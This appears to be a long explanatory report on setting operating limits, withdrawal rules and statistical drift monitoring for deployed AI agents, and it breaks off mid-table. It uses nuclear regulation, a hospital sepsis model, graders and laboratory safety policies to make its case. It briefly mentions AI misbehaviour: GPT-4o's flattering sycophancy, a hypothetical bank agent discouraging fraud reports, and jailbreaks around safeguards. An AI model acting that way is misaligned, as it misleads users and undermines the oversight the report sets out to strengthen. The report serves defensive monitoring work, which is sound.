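P(safe) = P(first layer holds) × P(second holds, given the first) × P(third holds, given both).

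If each of these is 99%, 97% of runs are safe. To limit failures to 0.1% of runs, each layer would have to hold about 99.97% of the time. Engineers would struggle to show this for a language model, because each step depends on the text that came before, and standard statistical methods assume independent trials.

When the robot leaves its ODD, the second layer can scale back the plan, hand control to a person or bring the robot to a minimal risk condition. A chat agent needs an equivalent of the minimal risk condition. If the agent is halfway through changing an account, it could reasonably undo the unfinished change and pass the customer to a member of staff, along with a record of the conversation.

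### Little evidence so far

Nobody has yet shown that any of these schemes keeps an agent within its limits. Khlaaf gives example entries, and Bensalem and colleagues make a theoretical argument without an experiment. Hsu and colleagues circulated their working draft in September 2026 and still need banks to try it on real agents. US banks also have no supervisory template, because the federal agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk management does not cover generative and agentic AI.

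Tuan and Sanyal's experiment tested only one component, the software that writes test scenarios. This software works from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, concepts and regulations. They compared it with three other ways of prompting a model to write tests, producing 1,800 scenarios for financial, insurance and healthcare agents in the United States and Vietnam. They counted how many of 125 regulatory requirements the scenarios covered.

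| Information given to the model that wrote the tests | Requirements covered |
|---|---|
| Job and industry only | 41% |
| Invented customer types and test categories | 33% |
| Extracts from the ontology as plain text | 45% |
| The structured ontology | 48% |

Of the three other methods, the ontology clearly outperformed only the invented customer types. Its lead over the other two could have been chance, and it was no better at exposing 25 faults the researchers planted. Even the best method left more than half the requirements untested. One of the two researchers founded the company that makes the platform, and the same person designed both the ontology and the checklist.

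The researchers also propose certifying an agent that passes at least 95% of its tests, rejecting one that passes less than 80%, and manually reviewing any in between. These thresholds are illustrative, and no agent in the study reached 95%. A single pass rate is a poor basis for approval, because an agent could fail every test of one serious rule and still score 95%. Hsu and colleagues avoid this with "floors", conditions that an agent must meet however high its average is.

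### How to write one rule

A list of permissions and prohibitions does not cover what anyone must do after a breach. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* has long required a US nuclear plant's license to include both limits on how the plant may run and the consequences of crossing them.

The strictest limits, called safety limits, apply to quantities such as pressure. If a plant exceeds one, its operator must shut down the reactor and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees. Automatic devices must correct the problem before the plant reaches that limit. The regulation also sets minimum levels of working equipment. If a plant falls below one, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the specifications allow.

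A nuclear plant's numerical limits come from its safety analysis. If the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, that becomes the limit, as the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual* explains. An AI model's limits should similarly come from the evidence used to approve it. If a company approved a model because it broke a rule in 0.1% of test conversations, the company has no evidence that the model is acceptable at 1%.

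At first, each plant wrote its specifications in its own way, and staff and inspectors interpreted the requirements very differently. The NRC began standardizing the specifications in the 1970s. In the format it introduced in 1995, each rule has three columns: the condition, the required action and the completion time. According to the NRC's *Certificate of Compliance No. 1014*, the completion time starts when the condition is discovered. A separate volume gives the reasons for each rule, which helps people decide later whether it covers an unusual case.

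Here is a rule in that format for an invented bank, whose customer-service agent must not give investment advice. Staff grade 2,000 of the agent's conversations every day.

| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| A. Graders find 5 to 7 conversations with investment advice in one day's sample | The head of model risk reads them all and records the cause | 24 hours |
| B. Graders find 8 or more, or nobody completes action A in time | The head of customer service takes the agent out of service and sends customers to staff | 1 hour |

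The second half of condition B matters because investigations tend to drag on. If the head of model risk has no explanation after 24 hours, the agent comes out of service without further debate about whether the evidence is strong enough.

### A full set of limits for the bank

Suppose this bank's agent may explain accounts and, with the customer's consent, change them. It handles 40,000 conversations a day, and staff grade a random sample of 2,000. The bank approved the agent on evidence that 0.1% of its conversations contain investment advice, and it considers 0.3% unacceptable. Graders should therefore find about two violations a day if the agent is performing as approved, and about six if the rate has reached 0.3%.

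| Measure | Time window | Warning limit | Withdrawal limit | Action at the withdrawal limit | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded conversations with investment advice | One day | 5 | 8 | Send all customers to staff within 1 hour | Head of customer service |
| Graded conversations with investment advice | Monday to Sunday | 21 | 26 | Send all customers to staff within 1 hour | Head of customer service |
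| Account changes without recorded consent, among all changes | Continuous | None | 1 | Software switches at once to a read-only version of the agent; staff reverse the change within 4 hours | Duty operations manager |
| Differences between the running configuration and the approved one | Every hour | None | 1 | Restore the approved configuration within 1 hour, or send customers to staff | Head of engineering |
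| Number of conversations graded | One day | Under 2,000 | Under 1,000 on two days running | Send all customers to staff within 1 hour | Head of model risk |
| Credible report of serious harm that no other row covers | Any time | None | 1 | Send all customers to staff within 1 hour, then investigate | Duty operations manager |

The daily withdrawal limit is eight violations, four times the expected number. Because the bank checks it every day, a lower limit would withdraw sound agents by chance too often. If violations are independent and the graders are accurate, this would happen about once every two months with a limit of six, compared with about once every two and a half years with a limit of eight.

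The drawback is slower detection. An agent at the unacceptable rate has only a 26% chance of reaching eight violations on a given day, and an 87% chance of doing so at least once in a week. The weekly limit covers most of what the daily limit misses. An agent at the unacceptable rate has a 99.7% chance of reaching 26 violations in a full week, while a sound agent would reach that total about once in seven years. The daily limit is still useful for larger faults. If the rate jumped to 1%, graders would find about 20 violations a day, and the bank would almost certainly act on the first day's results.

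The consent rule can't rely on graders, who see only one conversation in 20 and so would miss a single unauthorized change 95% of the time. Instead, the bank's software has to compare every account change with the consent records. A single unauthorized change is enough to trigger this rule because the agent should be unable to change an account until the customer has confirmed. If it does so anyway, a control that the approval depended on has failed, even if the average rate of such changes is low.

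When that happens, the bank keeps a read-only version running so customers can still ask about their accounts. The bank must approve that version beforehand, because otherwise staff would be putting an untested configuration into service during an incident.

The row on the number of conversations graded helps keep the other rows reliable. If half the graders are off sick, the count of violations will fall and the agent will seem to have improved. Similarly, the NRC's surveillance requirements make plants test and inspect the equipment that their limits depend on.

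### Changes that end the approval

The hourly check of the configuration needs a definition of which changes count. Hsu and colleagues list several that would ordinarily void an agent's approval:

- a new use or a more consequential kind of action
- the loss of a critical control
- new access, or new ways for agents to delegate work to each other
- a change to the model or the software around it that could alter the behavior the bank tested.

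In their worked examples, approval also lapses after one month, even if nothing has changed. Tuan and Sanyal are stricter about changes. They tie their certificate to an exact version of the code, model and ontology, so a change to any of these voids it.

Under the looser rule, someone has to judge whether a change could alter behavior, and people misjudge this, as Anthropic did when it capped the length of Claude Code's answers. Under the stricter rule, the bank might have to repeat the whole approval to fix a typo in a prompt, which would give staff a reason to put off useful corrections.

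US medical device law offers a way between the two. Since December 2022, it has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorize a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The ordinary rules apply to any other changes.

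The bank could write a similar plan for its agent.

| Change | Effect on the approval |
|---|---|
| New interest rates in the documents that the agent looks up | Continues after an automatic check of the figures |
| New wording in the system prompt | Continues if the new prompt passes a test fixed in advance |
| New model version, new tool or wider access to accounts | Ends until the bank has repeated its full tests |
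| New group of customers or new country | Ends until the bank has assessed that use |

For the prompt test, the bank might run 5,000 stored customer questions and accept the new wording if no more than eight answers contain investment advice. A prompt that produces advice 0.1% of the time would pass 93% of such tests, and one that produces it 0.3% of the time would pass only 4%. With a shorter test, the bank would more often wrongly reject the 0.1% prompt, wrongly accept the 0.3% prompt, or both. If it used 1,000 questions and allowed no violations, it would accept the 0.3% prompt only 5% of the time but reject the 0.1% prompt 63% of the time. Both tests check only for investment advice, so they would not show whether the new wording made the agent worse at something else.

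A bank's AI agent can change without any decision by the bank. A supplier may replace its model, or someone may add a tool to a shared catalog. Hsu and colleagues describe a bank whose supplier releases a new model version. The release matches an entry on the agent's list of disqualifying changes, so the approval is on hold until the bank has retested the agent. This works only if the bank finds out about the release, so its contract should require the supplier to keep the version fixed, or at least to announce a replacement in advance.

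Even thorough test results from an old model do not carry over to a new one. Bensalem and colleagues accept that, although their layers would stay the same after a change of model, engineers would have to estimate every probability again from new runs.

### Failures that nobody listed

Suppose the bank's agent starts discouraging customers from reporting fraud. This involves no investment advice and no account changes, so the agent would not breach any of the numerical limits. Bensalem and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the possible failures of a language-model agent at the design stage. OpenAI's experience with the sycophantic GPT-4o update supports their argument, and some of the worst failures may well be ones that nobody listed.

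Nuclear plants have a rule for situations that their other rules do not cover. The NRC calls it LCO 3.0.3 and teaches staff to turn to it when "something must be done but no guidance exists", and it leads toward a shutdown. The last row of the bank's table is a rule of this type. It lets the duty manager withdraw the agent without finding another row that fits, and anyone who wants to keep the agent running has to explain why.

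A catch-all can also be too abrupt. TSTF (2021), a nuclear industry task force, drafted a proposal to give plants more time in some circumstances to make repairs, prepare for a shutdown or ask the NRC for relief. Two managers could also read the words "credible" and "serious" in the bank's rule differently. The rule can apply only after somebody notices the problem. Graders who look only for investment advice would pass a conversation about fraud, so the bank should also ask them to flag anything else that troubles them.

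Giving the agent narrow access at first limits the harm from whatever the bank has missed. Tuan and Sanyal ran a screening agent at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, where its decisions had no effect. It missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A tester might not have thought to check for this, but the trial exposed the fault before the bank relied on the agent.

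Small trials are much less useful for finding rare failures. If a fault appears in one of every 100,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 has a 1% chance of showing it. At 40,000 conversations a day, the full service would produce a case every two or three days. Expanding in stages helps because each stage can reveal faults too rare to show up in the one before, but the bank has to run each stage long enough for those faults to appear.

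Stopping by default is the most effective of these measures, at least for actions. If the agent's software blocks every tool call that is not on the permitted list, nobody has to foresee all the ways the agent might misuse a payment system, because it cannot reach one. An approval that expires after a month works the same way, since the agent comes out of service unless someone renews the approval.

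The bank cannot apply this default as strictly to conversation. Customers ask about their accounts in words that nobody listed, and an agent that refused every unfamiliar question would be useless. The bank can instruct the agent to pass doubtful questions to staff, but then the agent has to recognize which questions are doubtful, which it may fail to do. The bank therefore depends on graders reading real conversations most of all for catching harmful answers. Its strict limits on tools keep an unforeseen fault from emptying an account.

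## How can monitoring tell that a model has left its limits?

Monitoring compares a model's current inputs, outputs or errors with a record from the time of its approval. Engineers call a change in any of these "drift", and they also use the word when the correct answer to a given input changes. A lot of drift is harmless, and some serious faults appear with no change in the inputs, so what an organization measures matters as much as the statistical methods it uses.

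### Three kinds of drift

For a model that predicts which card payments are fraudulent, X stands for the details of a payment and Y for whether it is actually fraudulent. P(X) describes how common each kind of payment is, and P(Y|X) is the chance of fraud given the details.

- Covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). In August more customers pay abroad, but a restaurant bill in Lisbon is no more likely to be fraudulent than it was in May.
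- Label shift changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y). After a leak of card numbers there are twice as many fraudulent payments, and they look just like the old ones.
- Concept drift changes P(Y|X). Thieves switch to small grocery purchases, so a payment that was almost certainly honest last year may now be fraud.

Real changes often mix these types of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of an epidemic, which changes how many patients have a disease while mutations change its symptoms. They argue that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful, whatever its type.

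### A sepsis model in the pandemic

In spring 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital had to make that judgment about the Epic Sepsis Model, which it used to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, made by the health-software company Epic Systems, gives a score from 0 to 100 that represents a patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. The hospital alerted staff at a score of 6, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

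The committee that governs the hospital's clinical AI had the alerts switched off in April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 patient arrived. Nurses had reported receiving more alerts than they could handle (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*).

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. It aligned the hospitals' records by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

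| Week starting, relative to first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

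Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts. The share of patients with an alert showed the problem sooner than the total number of alerts did. Two weeks after the first case, the total was only 9% above its earlier level because patient numbers were falling, but the share had already risen from 9% to 15%.

There are two explanations for the rise. Finlayson and colleagues say that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept drift. Many feverish patients now had a virus instead. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This covariate shift could have raised the share of alerts even if the model was as accurate as ever. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures don't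 show how much each explanation contributed.

Switching the alerts off was probably right in either case. A nurse who gets too many alerts can't act on the correct ones, and hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis. Michigan also lost less protection than it might have thought. An earlier study of 38,455 hospitalizations there found that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations, according to a press summary from NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute. Epic has since released a second version. It separates patients with and without sepsis fairly well, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a study of 227,091 hospital stays, still found a high alert burden.

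### Faults with no change in the inputs

In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. None came from a change in what users asked. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on 5 August the company began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. The share peaked at 16% on 31 August, two days after a routine change to how the company spread traffic across servers. Meanwhile, a faulty setting put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, and a compiler bug sometimes excluded the most likely next word.

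Monitoring user requests would have revealed nothing unusual. Anthropic's own evaluations also missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Changes to the deployed configuration can have the same effect, as the decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 showed. An organization that monitors only inputs can therefore miss such triggers, however good its statistics are.

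Banks have a good reason to monitor inputs anyway, because it can take a long time to learn whether a model's predictions were right. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender whose model predicts that 5 of 100 new borrowers will default within a year. The lender has to wait the year to find out whether the model was right, but it can check every month whether its applicants still resemble the people in the data used to build the model.

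### Comparing two samples

Most lenders make this check with the population stability index (PSI). They sort customers into groups and compare each group's share at approval, q, with its share now, P:

PSI = Σ (P − q) × ln(P / q), summed over the groups.

If nothing has changed, the PSI is zero. Suppose 50% of questions were about balances, 30% about cards and 20% about loans when the bank approved its customer-service agent, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The PSI is then (−0.2) × ln 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.24.

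Under the usual rule of thumb, a PSI of 0.25 or more is a substantial change, so a doubling of loan questions falls just short. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality for medical AI, sets the threshold at 0.2, which would make the same change significant. Neither threshold accounts for the sample size or the number of groups, which is one of the criticisms that du Pisanie and colleagues report. If users raise a topic that nobody had asked about before, the formula divides by zero and the PSI becomes infinite.

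For the sepsis alerts, the PSI between the first and last rows of the table above is about 0.14 if patients are grouped by whether they had an alert. Under the rule, that is a small change, yet nurses at Michigan had found the extra alerts unmanageable before the share of patients with alerts peaked.

A two-sample test replaces the rule of thumb with a probability, the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. For a quantity such as message length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

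D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|,

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of old and new messages no longer than x.

With enough data, this test flags even trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a lender whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and are 50.5% male now, with 100,000 people in each sample. The p-value is 0.15%, which most analysts would treat as strong evidence of a change. The change is real but unimportant, and the PSI is only 0.0001. Du Pisanie and colleagues also discuss a simpler measure, the largest relative change in any group's share. They suggest setting a lower value that starts an investigation, like a warning limit, and a higher one that means rebuilding the model, like a withdrawal limit.

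Text has no natural order, so a cumulative curve is no help. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only a function k that scores how similar two items are:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If the model has not changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, an analyst can pool the old and new answers, split them at random many times, and find the share of splits that give a result at least as large as the result from the actual old and new groups.

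### Adding up small signs

These comparisons treat each batch of data separately. For violations that occur daily, the bank can do better by combining data across days. Its agent averages 2 violations in each day's graded sample at the approved rate and 6 at the unacceptable rate.

An alarm set at 6 or more violations in a day would detect the unacceptable rate in 1.8 days on average, counting the first bad day as day one. But a sound agent would also set it off about every 60 days. The mean time before an alarm is called the average run length, and it should be long while the model is sound and short once it is not. The daily alarm does poorly because it ignores all past observations, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. For example, it would not go off if the agent committed five violations every day for a month.

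The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total. Each day the bank adds the number of violations, Y, subtracts a fixed allowance, k, and resets the total to zero if it has gone negative:

C(today) = max(0, C(yesterday) + Y − k).

*The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* (Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard allowance for counts like these, which is the difference between the two rates divided by the logarithm of their ratio. For the bank, k = (6 − 2) / ln 3 = 3.64. A sound agent's total drifts down by 1.64 a day, so it stays near zero, while the total for an agent at the unacceptable rate rises by 2.36 a day. The bank raises the alarm when the total reaches 8.

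| Day | Violations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 7 | 5.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.44 |
| 6 | 6 | 8.80 (alarm) |

No single day in this example reaches the bank's daily withdrawal limit of eight. The weekly limit of 26 would catch the fault if it began on a Monday, but if it began on a Saturday, that week's total would average only 22. The weekly count would then restart from zero, while the CUSUM would carry its total into the next week.

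Dividing the alarm level by the average daily gain gives a detection time of 8 / 2.36 = 3.4 days. A day-by-day calculation gives a slightly longer time, about 4.2 days, because the total usually overshoots 8 on the day it crosses. A total of 8 means the recent counts are 3⁸, or 6,561, times as likely at the unacceptable rate as at the approved one. For a sound agent, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 6,561 days.

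| Alarm | Mean time to a false alarm | Mean time to detect the unacceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more in a day | 60 days | 1.8 days |
| 8 or more in a day | 2.5 years | 3.9 days |
| CUSUM reaches 8 | At least 18 years | 4.2 days |

The CUSUM is almost as quick as the daily alarm set at eight and raises at most about one-seventh as many false alarms. Compared with an alarm set at six, it raises fewer false alarms but leaves a faulty agent running two days longer. Which is better depends on how much harm a false alarm and a late detection each do.

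The guarantee depends on knowing the approved rate, but the bank only has an estimate. If it graded 2,000 conversations a day for 20 days, the standard error of its estimate would be about 0.3 violations a day. If the agent's normal rate were actually 2.5 instead of 2, the guaranteed 18 years would shrink to less than ten months. Heidema and colleagues simulated CUSUMs with estimated rates and found that between 40% and 60% of them fell short of the run length their designers had chosen. They propose stricter alarm levels that allow for the uncertainty but slow detection.

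The method also works best for the fault it was set up to find. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) notes that CUSUM is exactly optimal when both the normal and the faulty distributions are known, but calls that assumption extremely oversimplified in practice. An agent with 3 violations a day is 50% above its approved rate, but its total still tends to fall, so the alarm could take a very long time.

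Running many monitors weakens the guarantee too. If the bank keeps a separate CUSUM for each of 100 independent measures, it can expect the first false alarm after as little as 65 days. Raising every alarm level from 8 to 12.2 would bring the guarantee back to 18 years and add less than two days to detection. The simple daily alarm can't be fixed with so little added delay. With a limit of six, at least one of the 100 measures would set off a false alarm on 81% of days.

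ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a method that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007 for cases where nobody can state the two rates beforehand. It keeps a window of recent results and tries every way of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

it drops the older part and reports a change. Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets how readily the method reports a change.

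ADWIN suits common events. If the share of customers who ask for a person rises from 10% to 15% after 20,000 normal conversations, ADWIN with δ at 5% needs about 3,400 more conversations to detect the rise, which is two hours of the bank's traffic. It is too slow for rare violations. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% with this formula, the bank would need to grade more than two million conversations after the change, which would take about three years. A version that accounts for the low variance of rare events needs far fewer.

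### Checking every day

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the analyst chooses the sample size beforehand and tests once. An organization that monitors a model tests repeatedly and stops when a result looks bad. If the bank tested each day's new conversations at the 5% level, it would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 60 days. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated an analyst who rechecks a growing sample after every observation, using a method meant to limit false alarms to 10%. The false alarm rate soon exceeded that limit. Dividing the 10% among all the planned checks keeps the rate within the limit, but the test then needs much more data to detect a real fault.

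A bet can limit false alarms however often the bank checks. The bank stakes an imaginary $1 that its agent has gone bad, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. Each day's violation count Y multiplies the stake by 3^Y / e⁴, so a day with two violations shrinks $1 to 16 cents and a day with six turns it into $13. While the agent is sound, the average multiplier is 1, so the chance that the stake *ever* reaches $100 is at most 1%. Statisticians call this running stake an e-value.

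The bet can react slowly in a long-running service. During a typical sound month the stake shrinks to almost nothing, and if the agent then went bad, the bet would need about three weeks to win back its losses. The CUSUM is the same bet restarted with $1 whenever the stake falls below that amount, so it reacts quickly at any time. Because it keeps restarting, it will eventually raise a false alarm, and the guarantee covers only the average time until that happens. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends this kind of guarantee to data that don't follow a Poisson or any other assumed distribution.

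Podkopaev and Ramdas use betting methods to build an alarm for harmful shifts only. The user picks a measure of loss, such as the share of wrong answers, and a tolerance. From a labeled sample collected before deployment, the procedure computes an upper bound on the model's normal loss. In service, it updates a lower bound on the current loss with each new labeled case, and raises an alarm when

lower bound on current loss > upper bound on normal loss + tolerance.

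If the true loss stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the user chooses. To catch a change that comes late, the user can start a new test at every time step. The average number of steps before a false alarm is then at least 1/δ.

They tried this on a network they had trained to read clean images of handwritten digits, setting the tolerance at a 10-point rise in errors. Blurring the images or drawing a zigzag across them visibly changed the inputs but did not consistently set off the alarm. Shifting the digits to one side consistently set it off, although that looks like the mildest change to a person. In a second experiment, with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently harmed performance. An input-drift detector could have raised an alarm for all of these changes.

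The procedure needs correct answers, or labels, for at least some live cases, though these can arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces the number needed by combining a few true labels with many that a model predicts. For a chat agent, a person or a model has to judge the conversation to produce either kind of label.

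### Asking the same questions again

It takes less work to ask the model a fixed set of questions at regular intervals. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this twice for *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in March and June 2023. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, about what a coin toss would score, although the model's name had not changed. GPT-3.5 got better at the same task over those months.

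Newer methods can find much smaller changes. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, or piece of a word, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. They repeat this several times because the log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, then compare each token's average with earlier averages. To test the method, they made 290 altered versions of five open models, some with as little as one step of extra training.

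| Method | Chance of ranking an altered model above an unaltered one | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 92% | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 88% | $332 |
| MMD on answers to 25 prompts | 67% | $146 |

Researchers monitored 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a model, every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. A bank could use the same monitoring to check whether its supplier has replaced a model without notice.

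Only 23% of the endpoints checked on one large marketplace return log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice, so that a tiny change to the model switches which one it outputs. This method needs only the output text and worked on 131 endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead sends every model the same fixed set of prompts and accumulates the evidence as e-values, so an operator can check continuously.

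These methods detect that a model has changed, but not whether it got worse. An alarm is therefore a good reason to rerun the tests used to approve the model before deciding whether to withdraw it. These methods can also miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of requests, an hourly probe would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, too rarely to distinguish the fault from noise. After those faults, Anthropic decided to run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

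### Grading real conversations

Fixed questions can't cover what customers will ask next month, so companies need to review real conversations. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so many companies use a second language model as the grader. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared such a grader with thorough human review of test conversations with a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, the grader caught two of the nine recurring faults that reviewers found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it passed all of them, but reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

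The grader had recorded many of the problems. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them described faults in the shopping cart or in the step where the customer confirms an order. But its scoring sheet had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalization), so it filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. The grader's findings could not have stopped a release anyway, because the company had never connected the scores to the check that decides whether a conversation passes. A conversation failed that check only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule.

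Some faults were harder to detect because no single reply contained them. One customer filled the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy, and asked to confirm the order. Each reply could sound fine, and someone would notice the mistake only by comparing the allergy with the cart. The study covers one agent and few faults, so "one in five" is rough. A company can still check its own grader for both weaknesses in an afternoon.

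If a grader's error rates are known, a formula can correct for them. Let r be the share of true violations that the grader catches and f the share of clean conversations that it wrongly flags. The true violation rate is then

θ = (flagged share − f) / (r − f).

Biostatisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders and estimates r and f from conversations labeled by people.

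The correction is unreliable when violations are rare. Suppose the bank replaces its staff graders with a model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean conversations. In a daily sample of 2,000, the model would flag about 12 conversations at the approved rate and 15 at the unacceptable rate, where perfect graders would find 2 and 6. Most of the flags would be mistakes. If the bank estimated the false-flag rate f from 1,000 clean conversations, the standard error would be 0.22 percentage points, which is more than the difference between the approved rate of 0.1% and the unacceptable rate of 0.3%.

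A grader that misses most violations is worse, because the figures look reassuring. If it caught one in five violations and never flagged a clean conversation, an agent committing violations at the unacceptable rate would reach the bank's daily limit of eight about once in 70 years. The formula also has nothing to correct when a check reports no violations, as in Zhang and colleagues' batch of 100.

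The bank would do better to use the grading model as a filter. It could grade all 40,000 conversations a day and flag about 236, of which 36 would be real violations at the approved rate. Staff who read those 236 would find far more violations than they do now in 2,000, while reading about an eighth as many conversations. They would still need a smaller random sample of the unflagged conversations to learn what the filter misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends choosing the conversations used to check the grader with the same sampling scheme as the measurement itself, since a grader may do worse on some kinds of content than on others. The grader is also a deployed model, so a new version can change the violation count even when the agent stays the same.

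### Complaints

In several of these cases, people who used the model noticed the fault before any instrument detected it, as nurses did at Michigan. Anthropic's users began to complain in early August 2025, but the company could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation until late in the month. Its privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, which made the reports harder to investigate. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026, before Anthropic explained what had gone wrong with Claude Code, users were canceling subscriptions and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users said the company's responses had left them feeling "gaslit".

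Complaints are a noisy measure. They increase when a story spreads online, and a fault that affects 1% of users produces only a few reports. They also miss faults that people enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which had done well in user trials. Complaints are therefore better suited to a warning limit than to automatic withdrawal. The bank could keep a CUSUM of daily complaints, list every change to the agent's configuration beside it, and require someone to read the complaints within 24 hours of an alarm.

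## What have laboratories and lawmakers committed to in writing?

When a monitor shows that a model has exceeded its limits, someone has to decide how to respond. The largest AI laboratories have published safety policies that cover part of that decision, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have added rules. Most of these texts deal with severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

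A promise to withdraw a live model is harder for a company to make and keep than a promise not to release one until its safeguards are ready. Waiting for safeguards could delay a release, but withdrawing a model may take away something that customers have built into their work.

### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023 and has revised it many times. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required stronger safeguards for a model that reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

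Version 2.2 also covered a model that needed the stronger safeguards before Anthropic had them ready:

1. The company would first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers, switching to a weaker model for one subject or making its monitoring more sensitive.
2. If such measures could not reduce the risk enough, it would "de-deploy the model" and put one below the threshold in its place.
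3. The withdrawn model could return once Anthropic could meet the standard for safeguards.

This has several parts of a good withdrawal rule. Users would have had a fallback, and the company had named a criterion for returning the model to service. Anthropic also had to choose, among interim measures that were safe enough, the one that changed customers' experience least, which would have limited the disruption from a false trigger. But the condition for withdrawal was a judgment that the remaining risk was too high, with no measurement specified, and the only deadline was to act "promptly".

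Anthropic's policy also required something close to an operating envelope. For any model that needed the stronger safeguards, the company had to specify beforehand what evidence would show that the system was "operating within the accepted risk range", and review its performance regularly. The policy suggested monitoring the response to jailbreak bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways around the safeguards. Anthropic could have set a warning limit on the number of successful jailbreaks per month. It also had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year, write procedures for restricting access in an emergency, and run exercises.

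### What is left of it

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0 in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. That version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains neither the promise to de-deploy a model nor the requirement to specify evidence beforehand.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
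|---|---|---|
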